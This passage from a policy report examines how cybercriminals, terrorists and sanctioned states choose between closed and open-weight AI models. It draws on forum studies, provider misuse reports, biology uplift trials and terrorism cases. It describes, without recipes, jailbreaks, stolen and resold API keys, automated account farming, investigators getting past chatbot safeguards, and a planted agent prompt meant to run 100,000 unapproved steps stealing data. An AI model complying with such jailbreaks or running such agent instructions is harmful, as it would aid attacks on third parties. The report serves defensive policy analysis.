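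States a little below the frontier have a more obvious reason to want open weights. Zhang notes that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An open model of similar ability would give such a programme the same help without a provider monitoring its use. Open models that match Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks may not match it in biology, but Anthropic's concern suggests that attackers with moderate resources include some with far more resources than criminal gangs.

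### Better safeguards on closed models

An attacker's gain from open weights can rise even when the open models stay the same. If closed models refuse more requests and their providers detect more abuse, the attacker's best option without an open-weight release gets worse, so the release helps the attacker more.

If closed models in the example blocked each outside customer 20 percentage points more often, the gain from open weights would rise by 6 points for the novice, 15 for the criminal team and 18 for the sanctioned state. Each increase is a fifth of what that attacker could have achieved with the closed model, so the most capable attackers see the largest increases. The criminal team and the sanctioned state would then tie at 30, and any further increase in blocking would put the state ahead. In practice the effect is limited, because an attacker who loses access to the closed model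 can still use an older open one or work without AI.

Real safeguards stop some people more often than others. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts, whereas the hacker in Uren's account usually met no resistance. If better safeguards stopped the novice 80% of the time but the criminal team no more often than before, the novice's gain would rise to 14, close to the team's 15.

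Tighter safeguards on closed models also do less to limit attackers who can switch to a good open model. If closed models stopped the criminal team 20 percentage points more often, its best result would fall from 40 to 25 without the release, but would stay at 55 with it because the team would use the open model.

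## How cybercriminals choose between commercial and self-hosted models

In the worked example, a criminal team did better with a large open model than with a commercial one. But most of the real cybercriminals whose choices researchers can observe use commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Company reports alone could not establish this, because each company sees only its own customers. Criminals' forum conversations are better evidence because they can cover any model.

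### Six ways to get a model

A criminal can open an ordinary account and ask only for things that look innocent, such as a web page or a script that sorts emails. Someone who needs openly malicious help can try a jailbreak on the same account. Others buy or steal someone else's account or API key, a code that lets a program use a model, with usage billed to the key's owner. "Dark AI" services sell subscriptions to chatbots that supposedly answer anything. Criminals can also take over a server where someone else runs a model, or host an open model themselves.

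| Option | Quality | Price | Effort | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, innocent-looking requests | The best public models | Free, or the normal price | Low, but the user has to divide up the work | The provider sees every request and can ban the user |
| Jailbroken account | The same, with some refusals | The normal price, plus replacements for banned accounts | High, because jailbreaks soon stop working | The prompts themselves reveal the intent |
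| Stolen or resold access | The same, if the seller is honest | Up to 97% below the normal price | Low for a buyer, higher for a thief | The provider sees the requests under another customer's name |
| Dark AI service | Usually an ordinary model under another name | $22 to $75 a month for one recent service | Low | The seller can see everything and may be a fraudster |
| Hijacked server | Whatever the victim happens to run | Nothing, because the victim pays | Requires hacking skill, and access can end at any time | The victim may notice |
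| Self-hosted open model | Poor for small models, good for the largest | From the cost of electricity to well over $1,000 a day | Moderate to high | Nobody sees the prompts on the user's own machine |

Criminals can use several models in one operation. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly banning people who appeared to use more than one company's models. For example, someone might write a fake investment website with ChatGPT and turn to an uncensored model only for the parts that ChatGPT refuses.

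### What forum members use

The most detailed evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of discussions of AI on underground cybercrime forums. The researchers searched a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for product names and words such as "LLM", "prompt" and "model". They kept only threads that began in or after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

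The team could not read all of these closely, so it drew three samples. The first contained 300 threads chosen at random across forums and dates. The second contained 300 threads spread across the topics that a program had found in the data. The third contained 2,603 threads that a language model picked out because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. Two researchers analysed these 3,203 threads, and one of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

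The language model was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers ran it on their own computers to keep the data under their control, much as a criminal might self-host for privacy. About 80% of the threads it selected were relevant, but it almost always misjudged what they said about AI coding. AI coding also looked far more common on the forums in the threads it selected than in the random sample.

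Hughes and colleagues found that forum members mostly used mainstream chatbots for ordinary work, such as fixing errors in code, filling websites with text to attract advertising money, writing e-books and helping with romance scams. Few of these tasks need a jailbreak. For malware, members still relied on ready-made scripts shared on the forums, which beginners found more useful than AI-written code they could not fix. The researchers saw no credible account of a member using AI to find a new software flaw or to make malware harder to detect.

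Members who did want forbidden answers had a harder time. Early jailbreaks worked well, but from late 2024 people complained that new ones were hard to find and lasted a few days or a week. Many said DeepSeek's models had lighter safeguards than American ones. Members then discussed open models they could run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer cannot update the copy. They found these models slower and much less capable, and complained about the hardware needed to run them.

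Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards on commercial models work better than their critics assume. A determined person can still get around them, but having to do so repeatedly makes large-scale misuse harder. The complaints about offline models support this conclusion only for people with similar equipment. Forum members were probably comparing commercial models with open ones small enough to run on a home computer, and a gang that could rent a server might have judged open models differently.

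Some scammers seem to have found small local models useful for simulating sexual conversations. In 2025 a forum member described people who gave a local model a fake profile, photographs and videos, then let it answer messages by itself. The member said a complicated question would expose it. A weak model that never refuses may still be good enough for a scammer who writes to hundreds of people, because the scam can work even if some of them become suspicious.

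The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups and gangs that communicate privately. Some communities may also have moved to Telegram or Discord, and people with a profitable method have a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues respond that useful criminal tools normally produce a trade in guides, services and adaptations, and they found very little of this for AI. Their argument is good for products that people want to sell but weaker for self-hosting, because a gang that runs a model for its own use has nothing to advertise.

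### The first half of 2026

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. The extension added about 77,000 threads in seven months, compared with 98,000 in the previous 37. That is roughly four times as many per month, although changes in which forums were covered could explain part of the increase.

The main change was that forum members began using Claude widely for coding, as programmers in ordinary companies did at the same time. They used it mainly for the general software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it, and others announced finished programs that nobody would pay for. Jailbreaks remained in demand but had become more elaborate. The researchers also saw more fraudulent offers of cheap Claude accounts.

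These findings strengthen the evidence that forum members prefer commercial models. When closed models became much better at coding, members adopted them rather than waiting for open models to catch up. The extension gives less support to the view that AI helps only people who are already skilled, because the hacker in Uren's account broke into at least 14 companies with little apparent ability.

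The data also end too early to show how criminals responded to the strongest open models. GLM-5.2 had been available for only a short time when the last thread in the study was posted, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro almost four months later. The members' complaint that offline models were slow and poor is therefore about earlier models.

### What dark AI services run on

Sellers advertised new dark AI services on most of the major cybercrime forums until late 2024. In many threads about these services, users asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking, and those who reviewed the services were often unimpressed. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned hacking or built a working tool with one.

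Few sellers could train their own model, so they had to use someone else's. According to Hughes and colleagues, Zilong Lin and colleagues examined 212 of these services in 2023 and found that they relied on only eight AI services. The table shows what researchers or the developers have said about five services.

| Service | What the seller promised | What it ran on |
|---|---|---|
| An early service that Hughes and colleagues do not name | A chatbot for cybercrime | GPT-J 6B, a small open model |
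| Xanthorox | A custom, self-hosted AI | Several commercial products, including Gemini |
| Kriminal.ai | A chatbot without guardrails | Grok, a commercial model |
| The service whose source code leaked | An AI without limits | An ordinary Mistral open model |
| Luciferus | The seller's own model with 120 billion parameters | Probably Alibaba's open model Qwen |

In 2024, the developers of the early service admitted that anyone could use the same uncensored model, or get equal or better answers from a jailbroken ChatGPT. The model, GPT-J 6B, is small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer, so customers were paying for convenience.

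Xanthorox is a clearer case of deception. Its seller advertised a private AI that ran on the seller's own machines, which would appeal to criminals who wanted to avoid a large company's monitoring. Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered that it passed work to commercial models, including Google's own, so buyers who had paid extra for privacy were sending at least some requests to a company that bans criminals. The group disabled the accounts and projects behind Xanthorox.

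The uncensored AI service Luciferus appeared on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller presented it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The forum advertisement listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's own website charged about $22, $35 and $47. Sophos researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer. It explained how such malware works and produced code, which the researchers did not run.

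Luciferus is one of the better-documented cases since July 2026 of criminals trying to make money from an open model, but Sophos has low confidence that the model is Qwen and could not verify the seller's claims about performance or privacy. The number of paying customers is unknown. The business still makes sense, because an open model keeps working for as long as the seller has a server, while a service that depends on a jailbroken commercial model can fail whenever the provider fixes the jailbreak or closes the accounts.

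For buyers of the most expensive version of Luciferus, the seller also promises a private model that runs on dedicated machines and learns from the buyer's own data, which a commercial subscription does not offer. The price is negotiated. A fraud group could use this model to imitate the messages that worked best on past victims. For less specialised work, the openly advertised service hosts an uncensored GLM-5.3 for $20 a month, so some customers of dark AI services probably pay more for a weaker model.

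### Stolen and resold access

Criminals who want the quality of a commercial model without using their own names can buy other people's access. Hughes and colleagues describe an active market in accounts for the main chatbots. Some buyers want to return after a ban, but many have reached their usage limits and want a cheaper premium account.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that this supply had become more professional. Publicly available software can register accounts automatically, pass phone checks and cancel a subscription before the free trial ends. Other programs combine many accounts into one connection, so the provider sees many light users instead of one heavy user. The groups Google names as examples have links to China and are not ordinary criminals. But anyone can download most of the tools, and Google says criminals also seek anonymous access to premium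 models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that stolen API keys are particularly attractive because a thief can sell them, run attacks at the owner's expense and hide behind the owner's identity. Companies accidentally publish many of these keys in their apps, websites or code. Criminals constantly search for leaked keys and sell them to brokers, who supply unauthorised resellers.

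The report covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it, found a victim's AI keys during a break-in and switched to using them for their own attacks. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another case, a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker alternated between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal use.

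A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 went further. This person had previously broken into hotel booking and financial companies, and had asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one set of stolen data. The criminal then stole API keys from an AI company and attacked roughly thirty more AI companies in about four days, with the stated aim of getting access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Someone with these skills could easily have used a good open model, so the effort suggests that at least some capable criminals care a lot about having the best model.

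Buyers of stolen access also risk becoming victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted Claude access, but sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their real Claude accounts. It then sold those accounts to other resellers. A criminal who buys discounted access may therefore get a weaker model than expected and reveal passwords and plans to another criminal.

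### Hijacked servers

Companies and hobbyists who host their own models sometimes leave the server open to anyone on the internet. The security company Symantec studied this by setting up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded what visitors sent to it (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*).

It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed settings. One group sent complete instructions for an AI agent and expected the hijacked model to run it. The agent was supposed to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, finding new targets, stealing databases and passwords, and installing cryptocurrency-mining software.

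The instructions also contained a long jailbreak. The attackers could not know in advance which model they would find or how good it would be, because exposed services include both self-hosted open models and gateways to a company's paid commercial accounts. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so the case shows what the attackers intended but not whether the agent would have succeeded.

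Criminals can also benefit from open-weight releases by hijacking servers that run the models. When more organisations run open models on their own servers, criminals have more servers to find. Criminals who hijack one don't need their own hardware or a contract with a cloud company, and nobody checks for abuse unless the victim does.

### Criminals who do not discuss their methods

The clearest exception to the forum study's findings comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report. It describes prominent criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google believes that the criminals used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the attack, and that its own discovery may have stopped them from carrying it out.

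The code contained many textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which a human hacker would have little reason to include. Google therefore has high confidence that the criminals used AI. It does not think they used Gemini, but it has not identified the model. The case shows that some criminals can do more with AI than forum members report, but it does not show whether they used a commercial or an open model.

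Serious criminals do use commercial accounts, according to company records. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% were used to write malware and 6.5% to help users move through a network after a break-in. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to classify what their users did, so the percentages may not apply to everyone it banned. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being seen.

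Fraudsters often have little reason to leave commercial models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. Most messages in such scams resemble normal conversation or advertising, and some of the technical work looks ordinary too. Google Threat Intelligence Group found signs that the makers of a fake cryptocurrency site had built it with Lovable AI, a commercial service that builds apps and websites from written descriptions.

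Some malware contacts a commercial model while it runs. A program that Google calls HONESTCUE sends Gemini a prompt for code that downloads and starts another file. The prompt looks harmless on its own because legitimate software also downloads and starts files. A capable open model would be too large to install secretly on most victims' computers, so the developer has to use a model hosted elsewhere. A commercial model is the easiest choice, but the provider can disable the account, which would also disable part of the malware. A self-hosted model would remove that weakness, but the developer would have to run a server that the police might find.

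Anthropic and the Cambridge researchers disagree about how much AI helps unskilled people. Anthropic says individuals now run campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Hughes and colleagues describe beginners who can't get their programs to work. Much of the difference probably comes from whom they studied. Anthropic selected the most notable cases it had found, while the researchers looked at ordinary conversations, where failures are common. Both accounts can be right if a few people gain a great deal and most gain little.

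### What would change the choice

The formula from the worked example, C × (1 − p) − k, helps show when a criminal would switch models. C is capability, p is the chance of being stopped, and k is the cost. For the criminal team, a commercial model used through false accounts had a C of 75 and a k of 5. The table compares this with four open alternatives, again using invented numbers. The last column shows how high p would have to be for the commercial model before the alternative became the better option.

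| Open alternative | C | p | k | Value | The team switches if the commercial model stops it more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on a home computer | 40 | 10% | 1 | 35 | 47% of the time |
| Large model on rented machines | 70 | 10% | 8 | 55 | 20% of the time |
| Large model that someone else hosts | 70 | 10% | 3 | 60 | 13% of the time |
| Hosted model as good as the commercial one | 75 | 10% | 3 | 64.5 | 7% of the time |

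A criminal who asks only for innocent-looking code might almost never be refused, and would stay with the commercial model in every row. One whose requests fail 40% of the time would still prefer it to a small home model, but would switch to any of the larger ones. This fits the forum evidence, in which people frustrated by failed jailbreaks tried offline models and were disappointed. The comparison also suggests that more of them would switch if they found a cheap hosted copy of a large model.

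Stricter identity checks would raise the cost of a false account. If that cost rose from 5 points to 15, the hosted model in the third row would be as good as a commercial model that never refused anything. But many criminals would have other options. A stolen API key belongs to a customer who has already passed any check. GTG-50020 also automated identity checks on cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces, and tricked people into completing real checks that the criminal could exploit. The same methods might work against AI companies.

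Identity checks would therefore affect beginners most, because they cannot defeat the checks or steal keys. Some would give up, and others would pay for stolen access or an uncensored open model. More capable criminals would probably turn to stolen access first, because it would give them the model quality they are used to.

Providers could make stolen access less useful by detecting it sooner. If a stolen key costs $30 and works for a month, the buyer pays about $1 a day. If the provider or the key's owner blocks it after one day, the buyer has paid $30 for a single day, and even a $75 subscription to a dark AI service looks cheap by comparison. Google recommends that providers study the network data of services that combine many accounts, and Anthropic urges its customers to guard AI keys as carefully as their other important passwords.

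Better detection can make investigations harder if it drives criminals away from commercial chatbots. Hughes and colleagues note that police could potentially watch criminals at work on these services. Police lose that opportunity when a criminal moves to a self-hosted model. However, the criminal may also become less effective by accepting a weaker model, so the overall result depends on how good the open models are at the time.

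Open models are probably already good enough for fraudulent emails, fake websites and simple programs, so price and convenience matter more to most criminals than further improvements in quality. Most do not need a model that can write an attack on the Chrome browser. In November 2026 George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said that open models were almost as good as the best closed ones, according to Stokel-Walker. But his company sells protection against attacks that use such models, and British and American tests of K3 in July showed a much larger gap in difficult hacking tasks.

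Price matters most to criminals who attack many targets. Trying the same simple attack on 10,000 companies would cost about $12,000 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $850,000 with Opus 4.5, based on the costs per network run that the UK AI Security Institute measured. Someone with a stolen key would pay neither amount, but would probably exhaust the owner's spending limit or attract attention long before finishing.

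Underground prices could give an early sign that cybercriminals are changing which models they use. Hughes and colleagues mention a seller who in 2023 charged $1 for an AI-made nude image of a real person and $75 for ninety. They suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work, because customers pay only for what they cannot easily make themselves. Researchers could also track the prices of stolen accounts for commercial models and subscriptions to uncensored open models. If stolen accounts became cheaper while providers were blocking more of them, buyers would probably have found an alternative.

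## Lone actors and terrorist groups

The best-known attackers who consulted AI used ordinary chatbots, and many of them did not have a problem that an open-weight model would have solved. Still, someone planning a terrorist attack has a stronger reason than a fraudster to avoid commercial chatbots. A fraudster who loses an account can buy another, but a provider that reports a would-be bomber to the police may end the plot. Self-hosted models should therefore appeal to terrorists, because no provider sees the prompts.

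### What holds each kind of attacker back

An impulsive individual decides and acts within days. A patient, educated individual, such as the radicalised microbiology graduate in Zhang's taxonomy, can spend months on a plan. An organised group has money and members who can share the work. The table compares the obstacles each type of attacker faces.

| Obstacle | Impulsive individual | Patient, educated individual | Organised group |
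|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Little, with no time to learn much | Often has the textbook knowledge already | Can recruit or train people |
| Hands-on skill | Limited to familiar weapons | Has to practise alone | Can practise and divide the work |
| Materials | Whatever is at hand | Suspicious purchases may attract attention | Has money and suppliers |
| Secrecy | Others have little time to notice | Leaves months of searches and purchases | Any member may talk or be arrested |
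| Time | Very short | Long | Long |

Impulsive attackers are limited mainly by time, and they are unlikely to spend it learning to install a model. A patient individual planning a biological attack is limited mainly by hands-on skill and materials, while one planning a shooting or a bombing mainly has to avoid notice. A group can overcome most shortages of skill and money, but every extra member makes secrecy harder.

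AI models mainly supply knowledge. They can also explain a technique or suggest how to avoid attention, but they cannot provide materials or manual skill. Two trials from 2026 show how much these limits matter in biology.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

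The five tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells and assembling DNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

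The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

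The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

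Participants often struggled to get good help from the models, which frequently gave them incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Beginners may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how a technique should look. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

To isolate hands-on skill, Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials for the trial, and participants didn't have to hide their work. A real attacker would have to obtain both and work in secret, although a patient one could take much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

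### Novices with written tasks

Scale AI and SecureBio helped run a second trial, which gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices questions and computer-based tasks from eight test sets. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

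Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers estimated that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

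AI did not help novices on one long virology task, where those with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, which suggests that a good part of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding and organising the right information. That help matters less to an attacker who already knows the literature.

### Why the trials differ

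Both trials gave participants models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so better models cannot explain the gap in results. The difference in tasks explains more, because a novice can score full marks on a written task by copying a model's correct answer, while laboratory work requires the novice to carry out the instructions over days and notice when something has gone wrong.

The results also conflict less than they first appear to. The laboratory trial did not rule out a moderate benefit, while the written trial showed a large improvement from a very low starting point. Molecular biology was a weak area in both. Laboratory participants had trouble getting correct DNA sequences from the models, and in the written trial, experts beat novices with AI only on the molecular biology test.

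Neither trial compared open models with closed ones, so neither measured the gain from an open-weight release. The laboratory participants used closed models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Their results therefore roughly indicate how much an uncensored open model of equal ability would have helped the same people, since it would have given the same advice and they would still have had to do the laboratory work themselves.

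In the written trial, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. This suggests that an uncensored model would have removed few obstacles for them. But their not mentioning safeguards is only weak evidence that they had no difficulty, and people answering test questions have no need to reveal a violent purpose.

Both trials also used models from 2025. The best open-weight models now score well above those on general tests, so a novice could probably get better advice from one downloaded today. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

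### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Most terrorists do not attempt biological weapons, and the documented uses of AI are far more ordinary. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet, recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, according to a count published by CTC at West Point. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count does not show how many of those deaths would have happened without AI.

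In January 2025 a US soldier blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said the soldier had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, including to ask about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given only publicly available information, along with warnings. An open model would probably have added nothing to those answers. Using one could have kept the questions hidden from OpenAI, but the soldier died at the scene and had little reason to fear what investigators would find.

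Four months later, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program, which they did not name. They also charged another man with supplying him with chemicals. If the charge was correct, the bomber relied on someone he had met online for the materials, which were the hardest part of the plan and which no model could have provided.

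A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is a better test of the value of privacy. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there. OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so. If the attacker had used a self-hosted model, OpenAI would not have seen the warning signs. But since OpenAI did not alert the police, an open model would have changed the outcome only if the company had decided differently.

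The best evidence about an organised group comes from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. Mohammed (2026), in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, reports on a study based mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members. They described using AI for planning and bomb-making as well as propaganda. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, adds that foreign operatives had trained members to use the chatbots on laptops with encryption software and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

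*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews from the summer of 2025 and early 2026, in which former members said they had begun using AI years earlier. Their accounts are valuable because few outsiders can observe a terrorist group, but interviews cannot establish how much the chatbots improved the group's attacks. The interviews also predate the strongest open-weight models.

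Boko Haram used VPNs to hide who was using a chatbot. VPNs are easier to set up than a large model, and they let members keep using the best commercial products. But the group could switch to open-weight models if a trainer who already prepares laptops for other members installed a small uncensored model on each one. The members would not need to understand how it works.

### What privacy is worth

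The argument that terrorists will move to open models rests partly on the kind of technology they prefer. The article by CTC at West Point starts from the sceptics' view that terrorists favour cheap, accessible and simple technology. It argues that an uncensored open model on private hardware fits this description almost perfectly, since it needs no account and no company can withdraw it.

How much an attacker gains from the privacy of a self-hosted model depends on how many questions they need to ask. Suppose each request to a commercial chatbot has a 1% chance of being reported to the police. Someone who asks 5 questions has about a 5% chance of being reported, and someone who asks 200 has an 87% chance. The 1% figure is invented, and real requests are not independent, because a user may learn to sound harmless or a provider may notice a pattern. Still, privacy should matter far more to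 a patient individual, who asks many questions, than to an impulsive one. A self-hosted model also lets a user rephrase a refused request without any risk of a ban.

However, privacy is expensive for anyone who wants better answers than a small model run at home can give. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per accelerator, a cell that spent its entire $20,000 on computing could run GLM-5.2 on eight accelerators for almost five weeks. Someone in the cell would also have to know how to set it up.

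Commercial chatbots are easy to use, and their safeguards don't reliably block harmful requests. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four produced feasible plans in under 12 hours. The information was not new, but assembling it without the chatbots might have taken weeks or months.

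Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. A persistent user can therefore get help from a closed model, though a real attacker, unlike the government investigators, would have to worry about each reaction. The tests support both the view that closed models give many attackers good enough help and the view that they are risky for anyone who needs to stay unnoticed for months.

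Some of the most useful help often doesn't trigger safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with single requests and no jailbreaks. The models refused about 80% of the requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised the overall compliance rate from 17% to 42%. An attacker who can get an answer by claiming to be a researcher gains little from a model without safeguards.

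The same tests show that whether a model is open or closed is a poor guide to how it behaves before anyone alters it. The models ranked safest were Claude, Anthropic's closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Two models without their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so the difference between open and closed models appears once somebody modifies an open one. In a later round, three in five of more than 130 models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). One complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail, so a model that failed did not necessarily help with most requests.

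Commentators disagree about how AI will affect terrorism. War on the Rocks published an argument that freely available open models will drive many of the risks of violence by non-state groups. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to exploit whatever AI becomes part of everyday software. It expects the effects to be cumulative, and propaganda and recruitment to be among the main uses. So far, the known cases fit the CSIS forecast better. Propaganda is also the task a small private model is most likely to do well enough, but terrorists could already produce it with commercial tools.

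An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as CBRN weapons. The risks that open models add should be assessed separately for each. Conventional attackers can already get much of what they want from a chatbot, so an open-weight release mainly offers them privacy. A biological attacker is more likely to meet refusals and might gain more from an uncensored model, but would still face the practical difficulties that defeated most of the laboratory novices.

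An impulsive individual gains almost nothing from an open-weight release. A patient individual gains privacy but has to accept weaker answers or put in a good deal of effort. An organised group with one technically able member probably gains the most, because that person can set up a model for everyone and the group has the people and equipment to act on the model's advice.

### Predictions about the first major attack

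The cases so far have been small by the standards of AI policy, with more than 70 deaths across more than 30 cases, or about two per case. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, written for Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a much larger cyber, biological or chemical attack. They finish with nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack, along with two hypothetical scenarios.

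Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, interviewed Casper about the work. The group counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds it took from laws on frontier AI. The financial threshold widens the range of possible attackers because a cyberattack could cause that much damage without the attacker handling any dangerous material.

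Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed frontier model. The prediction leaves open which is more likely, and it would be hard to prove wrong. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four leading closed products using common techniques. If terrorists did the same before a major attack, almost any closed model they had used would look poorly safeguarded in hindsight.

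Investigators would also need to find out which model the attackers had used. A commercial provider could search its records once it knew whose account to look for. With a self-hosted model, the evidence might exist only on the attacker's computer. Police who seized that computer could still find the model and the saved conversations, so self-hosting hides a plot better before an attack than during the investigation afterwards.

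## Sanctioned states without frontier computing power

Russia, Iran and North Korea have professional hackers, intelligence services and armies, but American export controls stop them from legally buying the best AI chips. The shortage hinders training models much more than running them. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 5,200 chips for three months. Fixstars served GLM-5.1 to 90 people from one machine with eight chips. At that rate, an intelligence service could give 1,000 analysts a strong open model with 12 machines, or 96 chips. A sanctioned state with older chips would probably need more, since Fixstars used some of Nvidia's newest, but a hundred or so chips are far easier to smuggle than several thousand.

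### Chips and domestic models

Russia is short of computing power, but it can train large models. Sber, the country's largest bank, pre-trained its first GigaChat models from scratch for the Russian language, according to *GigaChat Family* (2025). It did the same for two newer models whose weights it published in November 2025 (Business Report, 2025).

Sber's results are respectable but behind China's. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the description accompanying its 2026 model, reports that the base model scored 85.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 87.5% and its V4 Flash 88.7%, even though V4 Flash has a third fewer parameters than Sber's model. According to IT Brief UK, Sber said only that the new GigaChat came close to DeepSeek 3.2 on several measures. MMLU is an old test and most good models score highly on it, so the gap may be wider on harder tasks.

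Other Russian developers start from Chinese weights. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how the Moscow company T-Tech adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. T-Tech replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in the model's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones, which cut the number of tokens per word by about a quarter, so the model needs less computation to run in Russian. It then trained the model on 40 billion more tokens, with answers generated by a larger Qwen model, and fine-tuned it.

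Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the 40 billion tokens required about 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% of peak speed, that would cost about $17,000. Fine-tuning, producing the data and paying staff would add to this, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on computing in a year. The table shows some of T-Tech's test results, in per cent.

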